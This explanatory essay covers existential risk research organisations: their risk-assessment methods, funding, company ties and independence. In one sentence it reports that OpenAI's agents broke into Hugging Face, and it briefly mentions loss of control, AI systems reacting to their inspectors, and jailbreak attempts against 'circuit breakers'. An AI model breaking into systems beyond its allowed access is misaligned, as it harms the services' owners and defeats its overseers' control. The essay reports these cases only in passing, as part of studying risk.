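# Existential risk research organisations and how they assess the risks of AI

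## Existential risk and the steps of a risk assessment

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a disaster that leaves people alive but permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could become. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. A few dozen university centres, nonprofits and testing organisations study these risks, and much of the public knowledge about the extreme dangers of AI comes from them. Two of the best known are the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Cambridge University established in 2012, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco.

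Most of the work of existential risk research organisations amounts to risk assessment, which engineers and regulators have practised for decades on dams, aircraft and nuclear plants. Its terms and steps fit extinction reasonably well, but the numbers are harder to estimate because there is no record of past human extinctions comparable to the record of dam failures that engineers can consult.

### Existential and global catastrophic risks

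The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its standard meaning in 2002, when he used it in *Existential Risks* for any risk that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group in danger, which can be one person, a local population, or all of humankind and its successors. Intensity is how badly the members of the group fare. An endurable harm is one that victims can recover from or learn to live with, while a terminal harm kills them or cripples them for good. A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal.

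"Terminal" covers more than death. Bostrom's examples for a single person include a life sentence and permanent severe brain injury. The counterpart for humanity would be a world in which people survive but permanently lose the future they might have had, so an event can be an existential risk even if it leaves survivors.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious worldwide harm, which humanity may survive and recover from. Its lower limit is loosely defined. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a review of methods for firms that aim to build human-level AI, refers to several million deaths or a severe disruption of the world's social and political order, and counts existential risks as the extreme end of the same class. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could easily be a global catastrophe by this standard, but Bostrom does not call it existential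 because it would not permanently destroy humanity's potential. An engineered virus that spread unnoticed for months and then killed everyone would be existential. Researchers still dispute where to draw the line. CSER's website, as quoted in IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, mentioned only threats to the existence of the whole species, while *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) puts catastrophic and existential risks under a single heading.

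Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because people must decide on the knowledge they have at the time, and nobody could then rule out the danger. On this view, an assessment can be sound even if the danger later turns out to have been impossible, which matters a good deal for AI.

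### How engineers assess a dam

For a reservoir above a town, the hazard, meaning the source of possible harm, is the stored water. Exposure is who and what lies in its path. Vulnerability is how badly they would fare if the water reached them. A town with ten hours' warning loses far fewer people than one with ten minutes. Likelihood is the probability that the dam fails in a given period, and severity is the size of the resulting harm, usually measured in deaths. A reservoir above an empty valley is still a hazard, but it poses almost no risk to life because nobody is exposed. The owner can reduce the hazard by lowering the water, exposure by moving the houses, vulnerability by installing sirens, and likelihood by strengthening the dam.

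ISO 31000, the international standards body ISO's general standard on risk management (ISO, 2018), divides risk assessment into three steps. In identification, assessors find what could go wrong and from what sources. In analysis, they work out causes, consequences and likelihood. In evaluation, they judge whether the risk is acceptable or requires action. Any action, which ISO calls risk treatment, comes after the assessment.

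The Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) show the whole sequence at work. The Bureau is a US federal agency with responsibility for 360 dams and dikes in the western states whose failure could do serious damage. (Its terms differ slightly from ISO's: "risk analysis" there covers both finding the failure modes and calculating their risk, and "risk assessment" means only the interpretation of the results. Anyone comparing two assessments should check this sort of thing first.)

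At the Bureau, the team begins identification by writing down each way the dam could fail as a chain of physical events specific to the site. In one of the Bureau's examples, water seeps through fractured granite beside the dam. When the reservoir rises to a critical level, the seepage starts to erode material where the dam meets the rock. Nothing filters the flow, so the soil washes out and the gaps on the upstream and downstream sides join up. Attempts to intervene fail, the downstream face begins to unravel, the crest loses its support and the reservoir empties into the valley.

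Analysis puts a probability on each link. The chance of the whole chain is the chance of the first event, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on:

P(E₁E₂…Eₙ) = P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁) × … × P(Eₙ | E₁…Eₙ₋₁)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reservoir reaches the critical level one year in ten, that erosion then starts one time in 100, that the dam fails to stop it half the time, and that repair crews fail one time in five. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flood each year. If the flood would kill 100 people, the expected loss is 0.01 lives a year. The Bureau makes this calculation for every credible chain of events and usually adds up the results.

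In the evaluation step, the Bureau compares the total with a guideline, which is normally a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 a year. The Bureau defends this figure by pointing out that an average American's chance of dying from any cause in 2019 was about 90 times higher. If a failure would kill more than ten people, the guideline tightens in proportion, so for 100 deaths it is 1 in 100,000. The invented dam's total would be ten times the guideline. The guideline stops tightening at 1 in a million, because the Bureau judges that further spending on so safe a dam would achieve too little. The team must then write an argument, the "dam safety case", which considers the estimate alongside the dam's design, condition and past behaviour. The team may recommend leaving a dam alone even if it is above the guideline, or repairing one that is below it.

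Many of the figures come from the structured judgement of experts, so the process is less mechanical than the formula makes it look. But the experts have plenty of evidence to draw on. The Bureau's usual method for estimating deaths is based on roughly 60 floods over a century for which researchers could establish how severe the flooding was and how much warning people had. None of the 60 involved the sudden flooding of a very large city, so the Bureau sometimes uses simulations for that case. Existential risk researchers face the same lack of past cases all the time, and on a larger scale.

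### Events with no record

People mostly learn to manage disasters by experiencing them. For example, the US government's dam safety guidelines followed a run of dam failures in the 1970s. An existential catastrophe, as Bostrom argued, leaves no opportunity to learn from the error, and institutions that developed in response to survivable accidents may cope badly with it.

The most obvious difficulty is that humanity has never gone extinct, so the risk can't be estimated from past frequency. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) instead uses how long humanity has survived to estimate how high the natural extinction rate could be. If natural causes gave humanity a constant extinction rate μ per year, the probability of surviving t years would be e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. At an extinction rate of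 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so a rate that high is almost certainly wrong. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower. If the calculation uses the two million years that the whole genus *Homo* has existed, the rate that gives a one-in-ten chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000 a year.

This is reassuring about asteroids, volcanoes and natural dangers that nobody has thought of yet, but not about hazards that our ancestors never faced, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress. Under the same formula and one-in-ten standard, surviving the roughly 81 years since the first atomic explosion rules out only extinction rates above about 1 in 35 a year. Present-day AI has existed for only a few years, so our survival so far rules out almost nothing. The calculation also assumes a constant rate,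 which is a poor assumption for a technology that changes every few months.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that even a long record leaves out the worst events, because those events also remove anyone who might have recorded them. Their numbers can be illustrated with 1,000 imaginary Earths. Each has an even chance of a giant volcanic eruption while its intelligent species is evolving, and the species survives an eruption one time in ten. Eruptions occur on 500 of the planets, and the species survives on 50 of those. Adding the 500 planets without an eruption gives 550 with geologists, who find a past eruption on 50 of them, or about 9%. The true chance was 50%, or 5.5 times as high. The gap widens as the event becomes deadlier, and an event that always kills everyone never appears in a survivor's record, however common it is.

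Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that we could not have observed a fatal eruption in our past but denies that this biases the estimate. Somebody who watches a coin land tails 1,000 times should conclude that heads is very unlikely, and on Thomas's view the same reasoning would hold if a single head would have killed the observer. Species seldom survive long on planets with frequent deadly eruptions, so a species with a long history probably lives on a planet where they are rare. Thomas argues that this evidence for a low rate cancels the correction Ćirković and colleagues proposed, and that over a long enough record the observed frequency is about equal to the true rate.

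The dispute is over whether observers may treat their own long survival as evidence or must take it as given. Thomas seems right that they may treat it as evidence, since people do not normally discard evidence merely because they could not have observed the alternative. The answer changes estimates of natural extinction risk less than one might expect. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of the bias. In the simplest, where the ability to do science arises by one lucky step, the bias raised their upper limits on the risk by less than a factor of two. It became severe only if that ability had to take a long and nearly fixed time to appear, which they found implausible. The dispute hardly matters for AI, because it concerns how to interpret a long record, and Thomas grants that there is little evidence about novel kinds of catastrophe.

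Assessors of new hazards therefore have to work from mechanisms, tests and expert judgement. Dam engineers use all of these too, but they also get outside correction from inspections and the occasional failure. Nobody gets that kind of correction for an estimate of the chance of extinction.

### Assessing frontier AI

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. That level changes, so an assessment of "frontier AI" from two years ago may not describe anything now at the frontier. Qiao and colleagues deliberately define the frontier without a threshold of size or computing power. They also include the systems that developers build on top of frontier models, such as robots and agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision.

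Most researchers sort the dangers into three broad kinds, though the names vary. The first is misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do harm, for example to help design a pathogen. The second is an accident or loss of control, where a system acts in ways its developers and operators did not intend, and in the worst case they can no longer stop it. The third is slower social damage, where harm builds up from many ordinary decisions, as when competition leads companies to take less care over safety or people gradually hand over choices they ought to make themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments mandated in 2023, calls these malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

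The terms used for the dam also fit misuse fairly well. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats a model with biological or chemical weapons capabilities as the hazard, the release of a weapon as the event, and mass injury and death as the consequence. Like a reservoir, this hazard is also useful, because the same biological knowledge serves medical research. If the weapon were a pathogen, exposure would be everyone it could reach, and vulnerability would depend on vaccines, hospitals and early detection.

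Risk analysis methods from other industries transfer less well to AI. A dam has no opponent and does not react to the people inspecting it, whereas an AI system might do both. Koessler and Schuett reviewed ten techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and laboratory safety. They recommended most of them to AI companies, but warned that even all ten would not be enough for catastrophic risks. They were sceptical of relying on simple fault trees and event trees, because an AI catastrophe could arise from political and economic interactions as well as from the failure of a part.

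Evaluation is harder still. If the Bureau's sliding guideline were extended to eight billion deaths, the tolerable probability would be about 1 in 8 trillion a year, which no assessor could demonstrate. The Bureau's floor of 1 in a million would apply long before that, and the Bureau disclaims any view on what risks society at large should accept, so somebody has to choose a threshold for AI on other grounds. People will also have to make decisions before they have good data. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and delay may leave people unprotected.

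Some organisations do only one of these tasks, while CAIS appears in several rows of the table below. Staff from different organisations also work on the same projects. For example, people from Apollo Research, SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience helped write Bengio and colleagues' review. ISO does not count warning the public or advising governments as steps of an assessment, but its standard includes communication and consultation in the wider process, and this is how many of these organisations intend their results to have an effect.

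| Task | What the work consists of | Main organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Listing hazards | Cataloguing the ways in which AI and other technologies could cause serious harm | CSER; CAIS; MIT FutureTech, a research group that maintains a repository of AI risks |
| Tracing pathways | Writing out the steps from a hazard to a catastrophe | CSER; Centre for the Governance of AI; SaferAI, a French nonprofit; Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank |
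| Estimating probability | Surveying experts, running forecasting exercises and building numerical risk models | Forecasting Research Institute; AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers; SaferAI |
| Testing models | Measuring dangerous abilities and behaviour in AI systems | METR and Apollo Research, both independent evaluators; the UK government's AI Security Institute; CAIS |
| Grading companies | Scoring AI developers on their safety practices | Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit; SaferAI |
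| Warning the public | Drafting joint statements and collecting signatures | CAIS; Future of Life Institute |
| Advising governments | Briefing officials, answering consultations and proposing rules | Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank; Centre for the Governance of AI; CSER; Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance |

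## Who the organisations are, who pays them and how independent they are

Most existential risk organisations are small, and a few wealthy donors provide much of their funding. Several of those donors have invested in AI companies, and at least one AI company's nonprofit funds such organisations directly. These ties do not make an assessment wrong, but they matter more than they would in a risk assessment for a dam, because readers cannot check estimates of existential risk against outcomes and have to rely more on their trust in the people who made them.

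### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

CSER's three founders were Huw Price, the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge; Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal; and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had become rich as a co-founder of Skype. In 2012 they set out, according to CSER's history, to steer "a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources" towards human survival.

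For three years the centre consisted of little more than its founders and an advisory panel that included Stephen Hawking. In 2015 it helped organise a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. The conference led to an open letter, signed by thousands of researchers, supporting work on safe and beneficial AI. The centre's first postdoctoral researchers started that September. In 2016 it launched a second centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with £10 million to spend over ten years. Since 2023 both have belonged to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with a third centre that works on "human-inspired" AI.

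CSER remains small, with a full-time team of fourteen according to its website, though that figure is undated and may be old. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a page on the website of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, lists 18 members, including five affiliates or visitors and a deputy director, Jessica Bland, but no director. The historian Matthew Connelly, previously at Columbia University, became director in 2023. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site with machine-written summaries, the centre receives a little over $1 million a year, some of it from the Future of Life Institute. The source is weak, but the figure is believable because fourteen academic salaries would cost about that much.

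A team called AI: Futures and Responsibility does most of the centre's AI work. It also draws researchers from the Leverhulme centre, and is run by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former executive director of CSER. According to CSER's job advert *Research Associate in AI risk and foresight (Fixed Term)*, the team looks for neglected ways in which AI could do harm, develops methods for thinking about its long-term effects, and recommends good practice to developers. Applicants needed a PhD in a subject such as law, economics or machine learning, or equivalent experience, and had to be able to follow the technical side of AI. The post was for a fixed term, as grant-funded research jobs usually are, and a team like this has to keep finding new grants.

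Many of CSER's researchers study subjects other than AI. Charlotte Hammer works on health security, Asaf Tzachor on food supplies in a global catastrophe and Lara Mani on volcanoes. The centre has held more than thirty workshops, on subjects including the Biological Weapons Convention and gene drives, which are genetic changes engineered to spread through a wild population. CSER says that workshops it helped organise at the Vatican fed into the Pope's encyclical on climate change. The centre also helped set up a group of British MPs and peers concerned with future generations, and teaches a master's course in global risk and resilience.

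CSER studies pandemics and volcanic eruptions as well as AI, which is useful to anyone who wants to compare AI with other dangers. This breadth also gives CSER a kind of independence that specialist AI organisations lack, because it would still have plenty of work if AI turned out to be much safer than people feared.

### The Center for AI Safety

Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, founded CAIS with Oliver Zhang in 2022 and directs it. CAIS does research, advocacy and field-building (training, funding and equipping people so that a research field grows).

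The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) will not pursue work that makes a model safer only by making it more capable in general, according to its *Research Projects* page. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes of every kind, so it will score better on many tests labelled "safety", but it will also be better at hacking or biology if someone wants to misuse it. CAIS researchers argued in 2024 that scores on most safety benchmarks rise with general ability and computing power, so a company could present ordinary progress as progress on safety.

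The rule is sensible but hard to apply. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. CAIS also launched Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. More than 1,200 people had contributed to it by the end of 2024. The test does not make any model more capable, but it gives developers a target. CAIS defends it by arguing that nobody can oversee AI systems without tracking what they can do.

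The most valuable service that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) offers researchers outside industry may be its computers. It lends them time on a cluster of 80 A100 chips for free because experiments on large models cost more than most academics can pay, according to its *Compute Cluster* page. By the end of 2024, around 350 researchers had used the cluster and produced 109 papers, 77 of them that year, according to CAIS's newsletter *AISN #45* (2024). The A100 dates from 2020, and leading AI companies now have clusters more than a thousand times larger, so the researchers can study small and medium-sized models but could not train models close to the most advanced ones.

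CAIS also teaches. Its textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, came out in December 2024, and 240 people took an online course based on it. That year CAIS held a workshop on the safety of AI agents at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and accepted 34 of 51 papers. It offered $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks, with money from Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. The Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects* page lists "lowering barriers to entry" among the aims of this work. As a result of the work, CAIS has taught, equipped or published with many of the people best qualified to criticise it.

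Most of CAIS's known money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures gives largely on the advice of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. The table lists the grants in Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a summary of US tax filings, plus one from OpenAI's nonprofit that appears in Kindora's funding guide *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*.

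| Funder | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | $9,186,000 | none recorded |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $1,455,000 | $1,051,000 |
| OpenAI's nonprofit | $333,000 | $333,000 |
| Georgetown University | none recorded | $361,000 |
| Five smaller funders | $50,000 | $557,000 |
| Total | $11,024,000 | $2,302,000 |

(Kindora dates the two OpenAI grants to 2024 and 2025. But its "2025" grants add up to exactly $7,610,333, which is the total for 2024 in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, so its labels seem to run a year late.)

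Good Ventures gave 69% of the total over the two years. The fall in 2024 may be smaller than it looks, because funders file their returns late and gifts from individuals do not appear. About a fifth of the money came through charities that manage donor-advised funds: the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and two smaller ones, Vanguard Charitable and Daffy. In such a fund, a donor gives money to the host charity and then suggests where it should go. Only the host's name appears in the filings, so an outsider cannot tell whether any of this money came from people with shares in AI companies.

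CAIS lobbies mostly through a separate body, the CAIS Action Fund, which officially launched in Washington in July 2024. The two are separate because US tax law lets charities like CAIS receive tax-deductible gifts but allows them only limited lobbying. Under the formula that many charities choose, the limit starts at 20% of the first $500,000 they spend and can never exceed $1 million a year. OpenAI's nonprofit, for example, spent $7.8 million in 2024 and could have put $538,765 of it into lobbying. The Action Fund has a different legal form with no such ceiling, but donors cannot deduct what they give to it. It matters which of the two bodies published a document, because an Action Fund paper is part of a campaign.

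### A closure, a fortune and some testers

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was the field's first well-known university centre. Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 within the philosophy faculty. Its larger funders included the insurer Amlin, Elon Musk, the European Research Council and the Leverhulme Trust. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to FHI of up to £13.4 million over three years.

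Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. The faculty had frozen FHI's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Some press coverage linked the closure to a racist email that Bostrom had written in the 1990s and apologised for in January 2023. The controversy may have hurt FHI's standing, but it can't explain a freeze that began almost three years earlier. FHI did not close for lack of willing donors. Being part of a university gives a research centre academic standing and some distance from its funders, but it also lets the university decide whether the centre can hire.

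The Future of Life Institute (FLI), by contrast, is financially very secure. Tallinn founded it in 2014 with the physicist Max Tegmark and three others. It started its research grants in 2015 with $10 million from Musk, and in 2021 it received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of the Ethereum network. Because of Buterin's gift, FLI does not have to please a university or apply for grants. It makes grants itself, including to CSER and to FHI before FHI closed.

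Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, well before most AI researchers took the danger seriously. For most of its history it did mathematical research on how to make a very capable AI system pursue the goals its designers intended. In 2024 MIRI said that such research was unlikely to succeed in time, and it now puts most of its effort into persuading the public and governments to halt the development of superintelligence. It states its conclusion more openly than most organisations do. Its arguments are best read as advocacy, but that is no reason to think them false.

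The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute is a very small American think tank that Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded in 2011. Like CSER, it studies several hazards, including AI, nuclear war and asteroids, and it applies conventional risk analysis to them.

The evaluator METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and became independent in late 2023 under Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* summarises its 2024 tax return, which lists $13.6 million of income and $8.2 million of spending, about half of it on pay. Gifts made up 99.7% of the income and investments the rest. METR earned nothing from selling services, which fits its stated policy of not accepting payment from AI companies for evaluations. It has accepted free access to models and free computing credits, which are valuable to an evaluator, and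 a company can stop providing them.

Governments have also set up their own testing bodies. Britain's AI Safety Institute opened in 2023 and the US AI Safety Institute soon afterwards. Neither has to raise money from donors, but both answer to ministers or officials, who can change their purpose. In 2025 the two governments renamed them the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety" from both names. They also have some ties to the nonprofits. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reported that the Action Fund helped win $10 million from Congress for the US institute, and that both institutes relied on a CAIS testing framework when they examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Findings from a government institute and from CAIS may therefore rest on the same method.

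### How many people and how much money

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, by the software engineer Stephen McAleese, counted about 1,100 people working full-time in AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and related subjects. The total includes safety staff inside AI companies, so the number of people who could assess a company from outside is considerably lower. The count is also over a year old, and the field has been growing fast.

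The money is harder to count, because companies seldom publish what they spend on safety and funders disagree about which projects qualify. The visible funding comes from very few people. Tallinn supplies most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the field's largest funders. According to Longterm Wiki, the fund has given away $141 million since 2019, $34 million of it in 2025, mainly for AI safety. Coefficient Giving gave more than the fund's 2025 total in a single grant, which Stan (2026) puts at $36 million in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. The grant went to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems.

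Because the field has so few major donors, their preferences influence what researchers study, even if they never ask anyone to change a conclusion. Graduate students, for example, will notice which topics have funding when they choose what to work on. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several subjects, including research on whether digital minds could be conscious, and researchers in those areas had to look for money elsewhere.

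Fear of losing funders can also affect what people publish. *Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford and Luke Kemp of CSER, criticised the field's methods and its dependence on a narrow group of thinkers. Cremer wrote afterwards that some colleagues had urged them not to publish it, because funders might react badly. They published it anyway and Kemp is still listed as a member of CSER, so the field tolerates some dissent, though nobody can count the critical papers that people decided not to write.

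### Ties to the companies

Some of FLI's founders and donors have had ties to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, all of which FLI grades on safety in its AI Safety Index. Tallinn, who co-founded CSER and FLI and is a major donor to the field, was an early investor in DeepMind. In 2021 he also led the first large funding round of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Another of FLI's five founders, Viktoriya Krakovna, is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Musk, FLI's first large donor, later founded xAI.

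These ties are less alarming than they might be because FLI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, which would cost AI investors a great deal. The more likely danger is that it favours some companies over others, since a grader might unconsciously base its criteria on the habits of the company it knows best. Tallinn told the news site Semafor in 2023 that he had invested in AI companies partly to push them towards safety and that he thought he had failed, but this candid account of his motives does not remove his financial interest.

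Open Philanthropy, which made CAIS's largest grants, has ties to AI companies. In 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. *OpenAI general support*, its public page about the grant, stated that Open Philanthropy held no equity in OpenAI and that OpenAI's staff had reviewed the page before publication. Karnofsky later married Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic, and he joined that company in 2025 after leaving Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round. He has since moved the stake into a nonprofit, so he will not profit personally, but the causes he supports will have more money if Anthropic does well.

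Such disclosure is helpful and should be more common. It lets readers see the tie, but they still have to work out whether it affected anything.

Hendrycks became a safety adviser to xAI in 2023 and to Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers, in 2024. He took a token salary of one dollar from each and held no shares in xAI. This addresses the concern that a company might buy a favourable judgement, but an adviser can also become attached to the people he advises or to his own advice. His connection to xAI was relevant to CAIS's rankings because CAIS scores xAI's models along with those of its competitors.

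His link to Gray Swan drew more criticism. Gray Swan sells security tools and testing for AI systems. Hendrycks helped launch it with research collaborators in 2024, while the CAIS Action Fund was co-sponsoring a California bill that would have required AI developers to undergo safety audits. Opponents of the bill said that he stood to gain from the law he was promoting. Hendrycks gave up his shares, telling TechCrunch that he did so to send a clear signal, and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same. This was a good response to the financial concern, though it would have been better if he had given up the shares before anyone complained.

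Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, chairs the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI and has written papers with CAIS researchers. Gray Swan has also built products on "circuit breakers", a method from CAIS research that interrupts a model as it starts to produce something dangerous. CAIS has reported that people needed 20,000 attempts to defeat a model trained this way. The result may well be right, but people close to the method's developers had a commercial interest in it, so an independent replication would be more valuable than usual.

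OpenAI's grants to CAIS came to about $667,000 over two years, or 5% of the money in the table, and CAIS could have survived without them. But an evaluator that accepts any money from a company it evaluates should say so beside the results, rather than leave readers to find it in a tax return.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 also showed that several organisations had planned around one man's fortune without knowing where it came from. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had given large sums to existential risk work in the months before his fraud came to light. Bloomberg reported that CAIS received $6.5 million between May and September 2022, and in 2023 FTX's bankruptcy managers went to court for information about the payments. The Alignment Research Center, METR's former parent, said that the $1.25 million it had received morally belonged to FTX's customers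 and creditors and that it would return the money. There is little sign that FTX influenced anyone's findings.

### Money from AI company shares

The next wave of donations will probably come from people who became rich by building AI. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders intend to give away 80% of their equity. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, has projected that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both listings go ahead. He puts that at four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

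Berger's figure comes from a model, and nobody has committed to giving the money. It covers giving of every kind, and most of it may go to health, education or poverty relief. But even 1% would be $400 million a year, nearly three times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund has given away since 2019.

In March 2026, OpenAI's nonprofit pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*). That is about 130 times its 2024 total of $7.6 million. At that scale, OpenAI's foundation could become the main funder of the people who study the company's products.

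Stan argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is turning into "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". In finance, a derivative is a contract whose value follows the price of something else. If donors hold shares in AI companies, they have more to give when the shares rise, so the budget of an evaluator they fund depends on the success of the firms it evaluates. This matters for Redwood, which relies on the same funder that expects the coming wave of AI wealth. OpenAI brought Redwood in as one of two outside investigators after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

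The direct incentive is probably weak. A single critical report will rarely change the value of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars by much, and the effect on an evaluator's own budget would be small. The choice of whom to fund is a bigger concern. People who joined an AI company because they believed careful developers could make the technology safe will tend to fund researchers who agree. Critics of this money fear that it will pay for technical work done alongside the companies and leave out campaigners who want to stop them. Some people who share this worry still think the technical work is worth doing, and suggest that other donors move their money to advocacy. That division seems reasonable if enough donors without AI shares remain.

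### A field that trains and funds itself

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat and colleagues studied the field from outside in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). An epistemic culture is a community's habits for producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. Their qualitative study examined online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They traced many of the field's ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and to longtermism, the view that the long-term future deserves far more weight than it usually gets.

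Their main conclusion is that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. Forums and career advisers bring in newcomers who already accept that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Starting from that belief, the newcomers do research, make forecasts and enter competitions, and their results help to attract more people and money. Members later move into companies, universities and government. Much of CAIS's work fits this description, including its course, benchmark prizes and free computing. So do the careers of alumni of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), who have gone on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and Britain's AI Security Institute.

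A study like this can show how beliefs circulate, but not that they are false. Many young sciences had the same features, and the people who first worried about a danger usually knew one another. But because this field receives so little outside correction, shared assumptions can last longer in it than in most sciences.

For a reader, the practical effect is on how much to make of agreement. Suppose n assessors give equally uncertain estimates of some quantity, and the correlation between any two assessors' errors is ρ. Their average is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

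n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten uncorrelated assessors count as ten independent sources of evidence, but with a correlation of 0.5 they count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. The 0.5 is invented, since nobody has measured the correlation for this field. But assessors who learned from the same textbook and have the same funder are surely correlated to some degree, so ten organisations that agree may provide little more evidence than two independent ones.

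### Questions to ask about an assessor

Public records and a direct request to the organisation will answer most of these.

- **Who paid, and how much came from the largest donor?** American charities must publish their tax returns but can withhold donors' names, so the funders' own returns are often more informative. A university centre such as CSER files no separate return, and the only way to find out may be to ask.
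- **Did any money come through a donor-advised fund?** If so, ask who recommended the grant. An assessor that doesn't know cannot rule out a conflict of interest.
- **Do the authors, directors or main donors own shares in an AI company, advise one or hope to work for one?** Include competitors of the company under assessment, because a harsh verdict on one developer may help another.
- **What did the company provide besides money?** Free access, computing credits and confidential data all give it something to withdraw next time.
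- **Could the company see or change the text before publication?** Letting it correct factual errors is sensible. The assessor should say what changed as a result.
- **What would the opposite finding have cost the assessor?** An evaluator may lose access if it is too critical, while a campaigning group may lose donors if it concludes that the danger is small.
- **If other assessments agree, did the same people, tests or funders produce them?**
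- **Who can stop the work?** For METR it might be a company that ends its access, and for FHI it was a philosophy faculty.

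## Deciding which risks count and listing the hazards

Before listing hazards, a team has to decide which outcomes are bad enough to count, how far ahead to look, and whether to include slow damage as well as sudden disasters. Risks outside that scope won't appear on its list. Existential risk researchers disagree about all three choices, which explains many of the differences between their lists.

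### Whose idea of a catastrophe

Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers both extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Extinction is fairly easy to recognise, but identifying a loss of potential requires a view of what humanity could and should become. Bostrom's own view, set out in 2013, is that a good future requires "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. On this view, a civilisation that permanently stopped short of it would have suffered an existential catastrophe, even if its people were content.

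In *Democratising Risk* (2024), the book version of a paper they posted in 2021, Cremer and Kemp object that Bostrom's definition turns a minority's moral views into a technical term. Under it, they say, extinction in a nuclear war belongs in the same class as a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress. They trace the definition to what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs. Transhumanism is the view that there is value in people developing into something beyond human. Total utilitarianism is the view that a world should be judged by its total well-being, so that more happy people are always better. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should settle many of today's choices. Few people hold all three. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism,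 the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

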